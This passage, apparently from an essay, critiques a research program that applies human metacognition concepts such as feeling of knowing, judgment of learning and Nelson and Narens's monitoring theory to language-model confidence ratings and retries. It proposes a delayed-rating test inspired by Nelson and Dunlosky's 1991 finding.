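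The theory also implies that the program should fail when the monitor is poor, but the researchers ran the full program only on Sonnet 4.6, which had the most reliable ratings of the nine models. Gemma 4's feeling of knowing had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. If the program helped Gemma 4 as much as it helped Sonnet, its success would have little to do with monitoring.

But an engineer who had never read Nelson and Narens could make the same predictions. Under the metareasoning rule, for instance, an uninformative signal has no value. Engineers were also already retrying doubtful answers before they called the practice metacognition. The borrowed terms don't always fit, either. The program's rating after each answer is called a "judgment of learning", but in Nelson and Narens's scheme it would be confidence.

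One of the program's better design choices came from measuring confidence, which varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at the same question. The researchers therefore used confidence to decide when to try again but hid it from the step that chose the final answer. Li and colleagues likewise took their vocabulary from cognitive science but found the successful sequences in models' own reasoning. Even a well-controlled gain would therefore be better evidence about the usefulness of their categories than about any theory of how people regulate their thinking.

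To credit psychology, researchers would need a prediction that comes from findings about people and that ordinary engineering would not suggest. For example, Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky reported in 1991 that people predict their later recall better after a short delay than immediately after study. They attributed this to what is still in short-term memory just after study. The closest test for a model might be to have it rate an answer in a new conversation, without the working that led to it. Researchers could compare this rating with one made immediately after the answer, using the same number of calls. If removing the working made the ratings better at separating right answers from wrong ones, engineers would have learned from the human finding where to put the monitor. If it made no difference, the benefit of a delay might depend on features of human memory that models don't share.
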